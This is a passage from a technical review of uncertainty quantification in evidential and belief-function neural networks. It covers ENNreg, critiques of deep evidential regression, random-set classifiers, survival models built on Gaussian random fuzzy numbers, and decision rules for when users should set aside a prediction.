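Bel ≈ 2εf(y) · hσ² / (1 + hσ²),

which levels off much sooner. The table compares the best values of hσ² without a penalty.

| λ | Full formula | Shorter formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | None while hε² is small | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | None | 17 |

With the shorter formula and λ = 0.9, the loss therefore favours a precision of about 17/σ², the likelihood-based precision for 17 cases, whether the network has seen 20 cases or 20,000. This also roughly fits Denœux's simulation, where the noise variance was four times as high at x = 2 as at x = 0, so the best precision at x = 2 would be a quarter of that at x = 0. ENNreg's actual outputs will differ, because each prototype covers a range of inputs and the penalties also affect the outputs.

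Choosing h to minimise the loss on held-out cases would help little. Even if squared errors on those cases averaged twice the predicted variance, the best hσ² would fall only from 17 to 16.

### Why single outcomes don't reveal ignorance

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raise a similar objection to *evidential deep learning*, a family of methods that includes deep evidential regression. These methods train a network to output a second-order distribution by minimising a loss. Their paper, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argues that the usual losses don't encourage faithful estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

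Their main example is a coin. One common loss averages an ordinary score for a predicted probability over the second-order distribution. Suppose the score is the squared error, and a network gives equal weight to a 0.25 and a 0.75 chance of heads. If the coin lands heads, the average loss is (0.75² + 0.25²)/2 = 0.31. Putting all the weight on 0.5 would give a loss of only 0.25, and the same holds for tails. Spreading the weight never lowers the loss, so the loss is lowest when the network is completely certain that the chance of heads equals the observed frequency, even after a handful of tosses.

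Designers therefore add a penalty for second-order distributions that are too narrow. Bengs and colleagues state two further theorems showing that the network's output still indicates complete certainty if the penalty weight is too small, and remains uncertain regardless of the amount of training data if the weight is too large. They also simulated a fair coin and measured the entropy of the best second-order distribution on a scale from 0 (complete certainty) to 10 (complete ignorance).

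| Penalty weight | 10 tosses | 1,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

The simulation supports the claim that the level of uncertainty is arbitrary, because the penalty weight largely determines it at any sample size. But in every row with a positive weight, the uncertainty falls as the number of tosses increases. The entropy seems to depend only on the number of tosses divided by the weight. For example, 1,000 tosses with a weight of 0.1 give the same result as 100,000 with a weight of 10. This would happen if the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole dataset, although the formula in the paper counts it once per toss.

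A user of ENNreg could get a similar effect by dividing ξ by the number of cases. With the full belief formula, the average precision would then grow in proportion to the number of cases, as long as hε² stayed small. Bengs and colleagues consider shrinking the penalty this way, but object that the uncertainty would be under external control. The objection applies to ENNreg too, because the growth would come from the user's choice of penalty and not from the evidence.

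The proofs also incorrectly set the entropy of a completely certain distribution to 0 instead of minus infinity, as Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*. With the correct value, any positive penalty weight rules out complete certainty. The coin example with no penalty doesn't depend on this error.

A year later, Bengs and the same two colleagues made a more general argument in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). A score is *proper* if reporting one's actual belief gives the lowest expected loss. Proper scores exist for ordinary probabilities, but the paper proves that, under certain conditions on the loss, none exists for second-order distributions, in either classification or regression. It also shows that the loss of deep evidential regression meets these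 conditions.

For example, heads has a probability of 1/2 for both the fair coin and the untossed coin. Whatever second-order distribution a person reports for either coin, the expected loss is the average of the loss on heads and the loss on tails. The same report therefore minimizes the expected loss for both coins, although the person knows far more about the fair one.

A GRFN is not a second-order distribution, so these theorems don't apply directly to ENNreg, but the coin argument does, because ENNreg's loss also compares each prediction with a single outcome. If two inputs have the same outcome distribution, the same GRFN has the lowest expected loss at both, even if one has ten training cases nearby and the other has ten thousand. Any information in h(x) about the amount of data must therefore come from something other than the loss, chiefly the distances to the prototypes. The likelihood-based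 precision avoids this problem because it comes from the likelihood of the whole dataset.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian and needs a prior. The likelihood-based precision is a partial counterexample. It needs no prior when estimating the mean of a normal distribution, but in very large networks it needs an assumption similar to a prior.

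### Deep evidential regression under the same tests

*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), the preprint that introduced the method, describes each training example as adding support to the predicted distribution. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, show that the loss doesn't determine the amount of support.

One of the network's four outputs, ν, is supposed to act like a number of observations. But apart from the penalty, the loss depends on ν and β only through β(1 + 1/ν). The outputs below, all with α = 3 and the same γ, predict the same distribution for the outcome.

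| ν | β | Aleatory variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

No number of outcomes could show which row is right. The penalty doesn't show it either, because it favours a smaller ν regardless of the data.

Yet the method often gives sensible results. To find out why, Meinert and colleagues trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³, with noise of standard deviation 3 and inputs between −4 and 4. The epistemic estimate was high outside that range, as the method's inventors had found. But the aleatory estimate peaked at about 0.7 instead of 3. During training, large errors pushed ν down quickly, and the errors in the first few passes through the data largely determined its final value. Inputs that the network was slow to fit therefore ended up with a high epistemic estimate. Meinert and colleagues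 call the method a heuristic and conclude that only its relative values can be informative.

In another test, the outcomes were 0 except for a narrow spike at x = 0.5, and the noise variance was 100 times higher to the right of the spike than to the left. The network fitted the spike badly, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty was rightly high there. It should also have been symmetric around the spike, but the noise distorted it on one side. Dividing the error in the penalty by the predicted width of the distribution, and using a simpler loss, made the estimate roughly symmetric.

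*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) addresses another weakness of the method. When the predicted uncertainty is high, the training signal can shrink to zero, so the network stops learning from those cases. The paper adds a penalty that restores the signal, but this does not settle whether ν measures lack of knowledge.

ENNreg doesn't have the trade-off between ν and β. Changing h changes both the belief and the plausibility, so for a given outcome distribution the loss either has its minimum at a single value of h or keeps falling as h grows. That makes h more stable than ν, but h then depends on λ and the noise level rather than on the number of cases.

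### Comparing the output with a reference

Judging whether an epistemic estimate has the right size requires a reference to compare it with. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes drawing many new training sets of the same size, training an ordinary network on each, and measuring how much the networks' predictions vary at a given input.

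They tried this on a simulated problem with two classes and 100, 500 or 1,000 training cases, using 100 training sets for the reference. Without a penalty, one type of loss made the networks almost completely certain. With another type, networks trained on the same data from different starting weights gave very different second-order distributions. A penalty made the results more stable, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially at inputs without training data. None of the penalty weights tried, between 0.001 and 0.5, removed the gap.

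Jürgens and colleagues explain this by an "uncertainty budget". The penalty weight fixes the total uncertainty over the training cases, and training only distributes it among them. But their theorem on penalties is weaker than the experiments. It shows only that at least one penalty weight gives the wrong answer for at least one input, so a well-chosen weight might still come close to the right answer.

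Shen and colleagues calculated what several evidential classifiers learn when data are unlimited. With a penalty weight of 0.01 and a true probability of 0.7 for class A, for example, the target is the posterior distribution from a uniform prior and 100 observed cases, 70 of class A and 30 of class B. The target corresponds to 100 cases whatever the size of the dataset, much as ENNreg's loss with the shorter formula favours the precision of 17 cases. In their experiments, accuracy rose with the number of training images while the epistemic estimate stayed almost constant. The aleatory estimate also changed with the penalty weight, although the label noise did not.

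The same comparison would be easy to run for ENNreg. For n measurements with known variance σ², the variance of their average across datasets is σ²/n, which equals 1/h when h is the likelihood-based precision. A network with h = 17/σ² would match this reference at n = 17, but at n = 1,700 its 1/h would be 100 times too large. Neither Denœux's 2023 paper nor the July 2026 lecture reports such a test.

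The critics accept that these methods can still be useful. Jürgens and colleagues note that detecting unusual inputs requires only a ranking, which may explain why evidential networks often do well at it. Shen and colleagues see the methods as detectors of unusual inputs rather than measures of uncertainty. Meinert and colleagues say the exact value matters less if it is used only to refer highly uncertain cases to a human.

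This defence suits ENNreg, whose precision depends on distance by design. But ranking by h(x) also places noisy regions below quiet ones. Ranking by h(x)σ²(x) would remove much of that effect where σ²(x) is accurate. The value of h(x) itself still matters for belief intervals and for deciding whether more data would improve a prediction.

Shen and colleagues also propose a remedy. They train several networks on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The single network's epistemic estimate does fall as the dataset grows, and the method was among the best at detecting unusual images and its own mistakes, but training the extra networks takes more computing time. A user of ENNreg could similarly rescale h(x) until 1/h(x) matches the variance of μ(x) across networks trained on resampled data.

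### Is the distinction coherent?

Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two distinct quantities, which makes the discussion incoherent. They prefer to start from the decision a prediction is used for and the loss that may result.

Denœux's July 2026 lecture lists small samples, poor data and wrong models as sources of epistemic uncertainty. ENNreg's precision responds mainly to distance and noise, while the likelihood-based precision responds to the number of cases. Neither measures how wrong the model is. Precision can therefore be high for one kind of ignorance and low for another.

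Other objections concern measurement. Meinert and colleagues' argument implies that if a forecast of a hospital stay is wrong by three days, we can't tell from that error alone how much came from noise and how much from a bad estimate. Separating them requires an assumption, such as that similar patients have similar average stays. Bengs and colleagues add that epistemic uncertainty has no true value in the data, because it also depends on the model's assumptions. Jürgens and colleagues cite Wimmer and others (2023), who question whether total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatory and an epistemic part, at least when it is measured by entropy.

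By contrast, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, keep the distinction and derive measures of both kinds of uncertainty from proper scores. The squared error, for example, can be split into two parts. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and the forecast is 0.5, the expected squared error is 0.25. Of this, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 would remain even if the forecaster knew the true probability, and (0.7 − 0.5)² = 0.04 comes from the wrong forecast. Hüllermeier also criticizes evidential deep learning, so one can reject its training methods without giving up the distinction.

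The split between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is well defined once the inputs, the true distribution and the loss are fixed. In practice nobody knows the true distribution, so the epistemic part has to be estimated. For a normal mean with a known variance, the likelihood-based GRFN gives both parts correctly, with σ² as the aleatory part and 1/h as the epistemic part. ENNreg also outputs two numbers, but its training gives no reason to expect 1/h(x) to equal the epistemic part.

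## How does the approach work for class labels and survival times?

ENNreg learns from cases with known numerical outcomes. A classifier instead predicts a category, such as a diagnosis. A survival model learns from records in which many patients were still alive when the study ended. Researchers have adapted belief functions to both problems. For class labels, the output is a mass function on sets of classes, and for survival times, it is a GRFN for the logarithm of time.

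### Prototypes for classes

In Denœux's evidential classifier of 2000, prototype k has a reliability α_k between 0 and 1 and a degree of membership u_kc in each class c, with the memberships adding up to 1. For an input with similarity s_k(x) to the prototype, its evidence is

m_k({c}) = α_k s_k(x) u_kc for each class c

m_k(all classes) = 1 − α_k s_k(x).

Dempster's rule combines the prototypes' mass functions. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and bird, with one prototype each, and the bird prototype is too far from the input to matter. The input may be close to both the cat and dog prototypes, with α_k s_k(x) = 0.9 for each, or far from both, with α_k s_k(x) = 0.1 for each.

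| Input | Mass on cat | Mass on dog | Mass on all three | Pl(bird) | Conflict κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to both | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.053 | 0.053 | 0.81 |
| Far from both | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.01 |

Cat and dog are equally likely in each row. The first row comes from strong contradictory evidence that practically rules out a bird. The second comes from almost no evidence, so a bird remains quite plausible.

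The output does not distinguish conflict between prototypes from ordinary overlap between classes. A single nearby prototype that is half cat and half dog would give masses of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, much like those in the first row. Only κ, which Dempster's rule discards, shows that two prototypes conflicted.

In 2021 Zheng Tong, Philippe Xu and Denœux placed such prototypes after the convolutional layers of an image network, so distances are measured between learned features instead of pixels. How precise the warning is then depends on those layers, which may map an unfamiliar image close to a prototype. A last layer assigns utilities to possible answers, including sets of classes. Suppose the utility is 1 for the correct single class, 0.8 for a pair that contains it, and 0.7 for the full set. If we split the mass on the full set equally among the classes, the best answer is "cat or dog" in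 the first row (expected utility 0.79) and "cat, dog or bird" in the second (0.70, against 0.58 for the pair).

### Logistic regression

In a 2024 paper, Denœux also applied the likelihood-based method to logistic regression, a standard model for class probabilities. The relative likelihood of the coefficients gives a possibility distribution for the probability of a class at each input. To predict the class itself, the method draws a uniform random number and predicts the class if the number is below that probability.

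The simplest case has no inputs and is the same as tossing a coin of unknown bias. If 7 of 10 tosses landed heads, heads on the next toss has belief 0.51 and plausibility 0.85. If 70 of 100 did, the values are 0.64 and 0.75. The estimated probability is 0.7 in both cases. The gap between belief and plausibility equals the area under the relative likelihood curve. This gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of tosses, so this output passes the sample-size test that ENNreg's precision fails.

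### Random-set neural networks

The evidential classifier puts mass only on single classes and on the full set, so it can't assign mass to a smaller set such as "cat or dog". Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, trained networks to output a degree of belief for selected sets of classes. The method works with existing image networks because it changes only the last layers and the loss.

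Ten classes have 1,024 subsets, and 100 classes have about 10³⁰. The researchers therefore choose a limited number of sets before training:

1. Run the training images through an ordinary trained network and reduce the resulting features to three dimensions.
2. Fit a normal distribution to each class and draw the ellipsoid that contains 95% of it.
3. For each candidate set, divide the volume that all its ellipsoids share by the volume they cover together.
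4. Keep the K sets with the largest overlap, as well as every single class.

The experiments used 20 sets for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and 3,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Choosing the sets took 2 minutes for CIFAR-10 and an hour for ImageNet.

The training target for each set is 1 if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which scores each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction. The outputs may not form a valid belief function, so two penalties discourage negative masses and masses that add up to more than 1. After training, the software sets any remaining negative masses to zero and assigns any missing mass to the set of all classes.

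To predict a single class, the network uses the *pignistic probability*, which divides each set's mass equally among its members. If the masses are 0.5 on cat, 0.1 on bird and 0.4 on {cat, dog}, the pignistic probabilities are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for bird. Manchingal and colleagues interpret the belief function as a credal set, the set of all distributions that give every set of classes at least its degree of belief. In this example, the credal set allows the probability of cat to range from 0.5 to 0.9. They measure epistemic uncertainty by the width of this range, which is 0.4.

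The loss does not reward such a width. Cross-entropy is lowest on average when each output equals the probability that the true class is in the corresponding set. If half the images at some input show cats and half show dogs, the best outputs are 0.5 for cat, 0.5 for dog and 1 for the pair. The mass on the pair is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the prediction is an ordinary probability distribution with a width of 0. The pair receives positive mass only when its output exceeds the sum of the other two. Outputs of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, for example, give it a mass of 0.2. Such mismatches are probably more common on unfamiliar images, so the width may still be a useful warning, but it does not measure how much data the network was trained on.

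### Results for random-set networks

The researchers compared their network with two Bayesian methods (a Laplace bridge network and function-space variational inference), a deep ensemble of five networks, a related ensemble method called an epistemic neural network, and a standard network. All used the ResNet50 architecture. The last three columns of the table show how well each method detects unfamiliar images. They report AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, which would be 50% for guessing.

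| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 v. house numbers | CIFAR-10 v. scenes | ImageNet v. ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set network | 93.5 | 79.9 | 94.9 | 97.4 | 60.4 |
| Laplace bridge | 90.0 | 72.5 | 88.1 | 82.2 | 41.1 |
| Function-space inference | 80.3 | 62.6 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 50.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.7 | 78.8 | 93.8 | 94.3 | 55.4 |
| Epistemic network | 91.6 | 71.8 | 92.8 | 85.7 | 54.7 |
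| Standard network | 92.1 | 78.6 | 93.1 | 87.8 | 54.3 |

The random-set network is best in every column, but the ensemble is within about a percentage point in three of the five. The common training settings may also have put some of the other methods at a disadvantage. Manchingal and colleagues note that function-space inference did better in its original paper, which used a smaller network. The random-set network has the lowest calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on ImageNet (0.142, against 0.194 for the ensemble). On CIFAR-10 the ensemble's error is marginally lower (0.0482 against 0.0484), although Manchingal and colleagues write that their method has the lowest.

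Training took 113 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 427 for the ensemble and 85 for the standard network. A prediction took 1.9 milliseconds, the same as for the standard network. The paper reports 13 seconds for the ensemble, which is too long to reflect only five passes through networks of this size.

The detection scores use the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, which mixes aleatory and epistemic uncertainty, so they don't test the width. The paper reports average widths separately:

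| Familiar images | Width | Unfamiliar images | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | House numbers | 0.260 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.007 | Scenes | 0.587 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | CIFAR-100 | 0.072 |
| ImageNet | 0.238 | ImageNet-O | 0.272 |

The width clearly changes for unfamiliar images in the first three comparisons. On ImageNet, the difference is about an eighth of a standard deviation. ImageNet-O is a hard test because its makers selected images that a trained classifier confidently mislabels. With a vision transformer instead, the widths were 0.108 and 0.195, a somewhat clearer separation.

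The width also tended to be larger for misclassified CIFAR-10 images. This is useful, but an image may be hard to classify because it is blurred or because the network has seen few like it, and only the second reason is epistemic. An experiment that varied the number of training images would test more directly whether the width reflects epistemic uncertainty.

### Language models

*Random-Set Large Language Models* (2025) extends the method to language models, which choose each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary of about 32,000. According to Manchingal, the model groups tokens with similar internal representations by hierarchical clustering and predicts a belief function over a selection of these groups. Mass on the set {baseball, basketball} represents ignorance about which word is right, whereas equal masses on the two words mean that both are reasonable answers. The model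 picks the next token from the pignistic probabilities, which are the same in both cases, so the distinction doesn't affect the text and users see it only if the software also reports the masses.

In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026), Yang and others instead prompt language models for lower and upper probabilities of possible answers. This needs no new training, but it relies on the models' self-reported uncertainty.

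### Survival times and censored patients

Patients often leave a study or are still alive when it ends, so researchers know only that they survived for at least a certain time. Leaving out these *censored* patients would bias predictions towards short survival, because long survivors are more likely to be censored.

Huang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *An evidential time-to-event prediction model based on Gaussian random fuzzy numbers*, adapted ENNreg to this problem. The network computes a GRFN for Y = log T, where T is the survival time, with the same prototypes and formulas as before. The GRFN gives a lower and an upper survival curve. With y = log t and s = σ√(1 + hσ²), they are

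Bel(T ≥ t) = 1 − Φ((y − μ)/σ) − pl(y)[1 − Φ((y − μ)/s)]

Pl(T ≥ t) = 1 − Φ((y − μ)/σ) + pl(y)Φ((y − μ)/s).

Suppose a patient's most plausible survival time is 24 months and σ is 0.5. An ordinary normal distribution for log T gives a 92% chance of surviving at least 12 months. With a precision of 10, the belief that the patient survives that long is 0.71 and the plausibility is 0.98. With a precision of 1, the belief is 0.26 and the plausibility is 0.996.

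The loss for a patient who died at a known time is the same as in ENNreg, with belief and plausibility for a tiny interval around y. For a censored patient, the interval runs from y to infinity:

L = −λ ln Bel([y, ∞)) − (1 − λ) ln Pl([y, ∞)).

If a patient was last seen alive at 12 months, any prediction that makes survival beyond 12 months credible therefore scores well, however long the predicted survival. Unlike the classical Cox model, the method doesn't assume *proportional hazards*. Under that assumption, if one patient's risk of dying is twice another's today, it is twice as high at every later time.

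### Accuracy on patient data

In their longer paper, Huang and colleagues compare the model with seven others, including the Cox model, random survival forests and several neural networks, on four datasets. The concordance index is the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order of survival, and random ordering scores about 0.5. The integrated Brier score averages the squared error of the predicted survival probabilities over time, so lower is better. Predicting 50% for everyone at all times would score about 0.25.

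| Dataset | Patients | Censored | Concordance: ENNreg | Concordance: best rival | Brier: ENNreg | Brier: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC (breast cancer) | 1,904 | 42% | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.167 | 0.165 |
| GBSG (breast cancer) | 2,232 | 43% | 0.679 | 0.673 | 0.178 | 0.179 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill patients) | 8,873 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.626 | 0.196 | 0.192 |
| MIMIC-IV (intensive care) | 53,512 | 89% | 0.845 | 0.841 | 0.190 | 0.184 |

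ENNreg has the highest concordance on three datasets and ties on the fourth, but its leads of 0.003 to 0.006 are about as large as the standard errors of its scores (0.003 to 0.007). It has the best Brier score only on GBSG. It is a competitive survival model but has no clear advantage over the best alternative for each dataset.

The intensive-care results need extra caution because the researchers treated patients as censored when they left hospital alive. Doctors discharge patients who are recovering, so censoring depends on health, but the weights in the Brier score are valid only if it does not.

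None of these scores tests the precision h(x). A Brier score needs one survival probability per patient, but the model produces a lower and an upper one, and Huang and colleagues don't specify which they used.

### What happened to the precision

Huang and colleagues checked the coverage of the belief intervals only on simulated data. In one simulation with 2,000 cases, both the belief intervals and the ordinary ones were calibrated when no cases were censored. When half the cases were censored, the precision fell and the belief intervals became more cautious than the ordinary ones. This is appropriate because censoring removes information, but the lost information may not be the only cause. The predictions also became biased towards long survival, and in ENNreg larger errors lower the precision even when the amount of information stays the same.

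Other simulations compared the predicted survival curves with the true ones. The lower and upper curves were reasonable bounds on two datasets of 5,000 cases. On a third dataset, which had 25,000 cases and non-proportional hazards, the gap between the two curves was very large. The researchers suggest that this may be because the task was harder to learn. If so, the size of the gap depended more on the difficulty of the task than on the amount of data.

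The settings can also explain wide gaps. In these simulations and on the patient data, λ was 0.1 instead of the usual 0.9, and both penalties were zero. If the means and variances are predicted correctly, the loss for uncensored cases is then lowest at hσ² = 0.13, by the earlier calculation. This value doesn't depend on the number of patients in the data, and it corresponds to the likelihood-based precision for about an eighth of a patient. At that precision, 90% belief intervals are about four times as wide as necessary. They would still count as calibrated, because Denœux's definition allows intervals to be too wide.

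### Weighting data sources by reliability

Hospitals often have several kinds of data on a patient, and some are less trustworthy than others. *EsurvFusion* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2024) trains one ENNreg for each source and gives source i a reliability r_i between 0 and 1. It multiplies the source's precision h_i by r_i, so a source with r_i = 0 becomes vacuous. It then combines the sources' means and adjusted precisions r_i h_i in the same way that ENNreg combines the means and precisions of its prototypes.

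Suppose clinical records predict a log survival time of 3 (20 months) and a scan predicts 4 (55 months), both with precision 10. If both sources are fully reliable, the combined mean is 3.5 (33 months) and the precision is 20. If the scan's reliability is only 0.2, the mean is 3.17 (24 months) and the precision is 12.

On 388 patients with head and neck cancer, the method reached a concordance of 0.703 using clinical records and scans. The best rival, which averaged the predictions of two separate networks, reached 0.686. Several other ways of combining the sources did worse than clinical records alone, so combining them well is difficult. The researchers also report that the method had the best concordance on three cancers with clinical and genetic data. Its 5.5-point lead for colorectal cancer is doubtful because four rivals have the same scores there as for bladder cancer, which suggests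 a copying error.

The data cannot determine the learned reliabilities, which Huang and colleagues interpret as the contribution of each source. The loss depends on r_i and h_i only through their product, and both are learned, so halving a source's reliability and doubling its prototypes' precisions would leave every prediction unchanged. The value of r_i therefore depends on the starting point and the course of training.

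This may explain an odd result in their experiments. Before the sources were combined, the clinical network had a reliability of 0.57 and the scan network 0.92, although the clinical network was more accurate. The researchers suggest that an accurate model may be overconfident. Adding r_i also raised the clinical network's concordance from 0.658 to 0.676. Since r_i doesn't let a single network make any prediction it couldn't make before, the gain must come from chance or a different training path.

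Each reliability is also the same for all patients, so it can reflect that scans are generally less informative than clinical records, but not that one patient's scan is blurred.

### Tissue images

*DPsurv* (Xing, Huang and colleagues, 2026) predicts survival from digital images of cancer tissue slides, which can contain billions of pixels. A pretrained network converts small patches of the slide into features, and a statistical model sorts the patches into tissue types, such as tumour or dead tissue. Prototypes for each type then produce a GRFN, and the prediction for the slide is a mixture of these GRFNs, weighted by each type's share of the tissue.

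If 70% of the tissue gives a belief of 0.8 in surviving two years and 30% gives a belief of 0.1, the mixture's belief is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. The mixture therefore keeps disagreement between tissue types visible, whereas the product-intersection rule would hide it.

The method had the highest average concordance across five cancers, 0.704, compared with 0.674 for the next best method, a Bayesian network. The earlier GRFN survival model had the lowest, 0.598, which Xing and colleagues attribute to its poor fit with the many features of slide images. The new method's average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.310, compared with 0.54 to 0.88 for the other methods. But predicting a 50% chance of survival for everyone would score 0.25, so the large lead partly reflects very poor survival probabilities from the other methods.

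Two design choices weaken the precision as a measure of ignorance. The similarity is based on the angle between feature vectors, and the distance in its formula can't exceed 1, so the precision never falls to zero for unfamiliar tissue. With γ² = 1, the least similar tissue keeps 37% of a prototype's precision. The loss also uses only a weighted average of the lower and upper survival curves, so a low precision can partly substitute for a large variance.

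The calibration plots are the best evidence that the precision is useful on real patients. Ordinary intervals tended to be too narrow for all five cancers, and the coverage of belief intervals, which take the precision into account, was closer to the stated level. However, the plots include only patients who died during follow-up, who had shorter survival times on average than the rest. The plots also pool these patients, so they can't be used to check whether the intervals widened most for the patients whose survival the network predicted worst.

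## When should a user refuse to rely on a prediction?

The simplest rule is to refuse any prediction whose precision h is below a set minimum. Because h depends on the unit of the outcome and on training settings such as λ, the user has to set this minimum from data. For example, a hospital could refuse any prediction whose h is lower than the h of 95% of its past patients. It would then refuse about 5% of predictions for ordinary patients, but the rule doesn't limit the errors in the other predictions.

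A limit on the width of the belief interval is easier to interpret. A ward that plans its beds a week ahead might refuse any forecast whose 90% belief interval spans more than seven days. Under this rule, the ward would also refuse forecasts for patients whose recovery times vary a lot, even if h is high.

Neither rule depends on what the user will do with the prediction. If the decision depends on whether the outcome will exceed a limit, the user can instead compute bounds on the chance that it will.

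### The chance of crossing a limit

Suppose a network predicts the load on a machine part with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and the part breaks if the load exceeds 3. Setting y = 3 in the formulas for the lower and upper survival curves gives the belief and plausibility that the load exceeds 3, which serve as lower and upper bounds on the probability that it does.

A plain normal distribution gives a chance of 0.00135. For h = 10, pl(3) is 0.00504, s is 3.32 and Φ(3/3.32) is 0.817. The lower bound is therefore 0.00135 − 0.00504 × 0.183 = 0.0004, and the upper bound is 0.00135 + 0.00504 × 0.817 = 0.0055. The last column of the table assumes that a break costs 100.

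| Precision h | Lower bound | Upper bound | Expected cost of running the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.00135 | 0.00135 | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.0055 | 0.04 to 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.075 | 0.01 to 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.63 | 0.001 to 63 |

If stopping the machine costs 1, running it is cheaper at h = 10 under either bound. At h = 0.1, the cheaper option depends on which bound is used. But if the part could bear a load of 15, the upper bound at h = 0.1 would be 0.00003, and running would clearly be cheaper. A user who required a minimum h above 0.1 would then have refused a prediction that was good enough for this decision.

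The bounds are only as reliable as the value of h. Denœux had to multiply h by 0.1 on the Concrete data to make the intervals wide enough. The same correction here would reduce h from 10 to 1 and raise the upper bound from 0.0055 to 0.075.

In a July 2026 lecture, Denœux proposes capping the plausibility of failure in engineering design. His example is a short column whose dimensions keep the probability of failure at or below 0.00621 when the distributions of the load and material strength are known. Making the inputs imprecise by 5% of their means raises the plausibility of failure to 0.040, and 10% raises it to 0.156. A quick calculation that replaces the column's equation with a single linear approximation gives only 0.00375 for the 5% case, so the column would wrongly pass a cap of 0.00621. The likelihood-based precision for neural networks uses a similar approximation, so its bounds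 could be too narrow for the same reason.

### Cautious, optimistic and mixed rules

Denœux's review *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) compares several ways to choose between options when belief and plausibility differ. A cautious user judges each option by its worst expected result, and an optimistic user by its best. The Hurwicz rule takes a weighted average of the two, with weight α, called the pessimism index, on the worst result and 1 − α on the best. Under interval dominance, a user prefers an option only if its worst expected result is at least as good as the other option's best.

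| Rule | Cost of running, h = 10 | Decision | Cost of running, h = 0.1 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.55 | Run | 63 | Stop |
| Optimistic | 0.04 | Run | 0.001 | Run |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 0.29 | Run | 32 | Stop |
| Interval dominance | 0.04 to 0.55 | Run | 0.001 to 63 | Undecided |

When the bounds are wide, a user following the cautious rule acts almost as if disaster were forecast, while one following the optimistic rule ignores the danger. Under the Hurwicz rule with h = 0.1, the user stops the machine for any α above about 0.016, because a break is so expensive. Interval dominance gives a natural criterion for refusal. The user relies on the prediction if one option is better under both bounds, and otherwise asks for help.

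Interval dominance can leave too much undecided. In the review's example of four investments, it can't rank any pair. The cautious rule ranks one investment second, with an expected utility of 29.0, while the optimistic rule ranks it last, with 35.6. Another investment has both the highest lower value (30.2) and the highest upper value (54.8), so it ranks first for every α. A weaker criterion, *interval bound dominance*, compares lower values with each other and upper values with each other, so it selects this investment.

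A user could also convert the belief function into pignistic probabilities, which split each set's mass equally among its members. But the result depends on how the user lists the outcomes. With no evidence, failure gets probability 1/2 if the listed outcomes are "the part breaks" and "the part holds". If the list separates small cracks from complete breaks, the two kinds of failure together get 2/3. The Hurwicz rule avoids this problem, but the user has to choose α.

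No refusal rule works well if h is low for every input. In the survival models trained with λ = 0.1, the loss is lowest when hσ² is about 0.13, even for familiar patients. An outcome more than three standard deviations above the mean then has a plausibility of 0.56, so a cautious user would refuse nearly every forecast.

### How researchers test warnings

In a rejection test, researchers rank the test cases by an uncertainty score, remove the most uncertain ones, and measure the error on the rest, repeating this for every share of rejected cases. If four predictions have squared errors of 1, 1, 4 and 10, the average is 4. Rejecting the worst prediction lowers the average to 2, but rejecting one of the best raises it to 5. With a good score, the error falls steadily as the share of rejected cases grows.

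In an out-of-distribution test, researchers mix ordinary inputs with unfamiliar ones and check whether the unfamiliar ones get higher scores. They usually report AUROC.

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, show that these tests reward different scores. They split a prediction's expected error into an aleatory part A, which even the best possible predictor would have, and an epistemic part E, which they call the *regret*. If a user wants to accept as many cases as possible while limiting both the average error and the average regret, the best score is

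(1 − w)A + wE,

where w lies between 1/2 and 1 and depends on the two limits. With w = 1/2 the user ranks cases by total error, and with w = 1 by regret alone.

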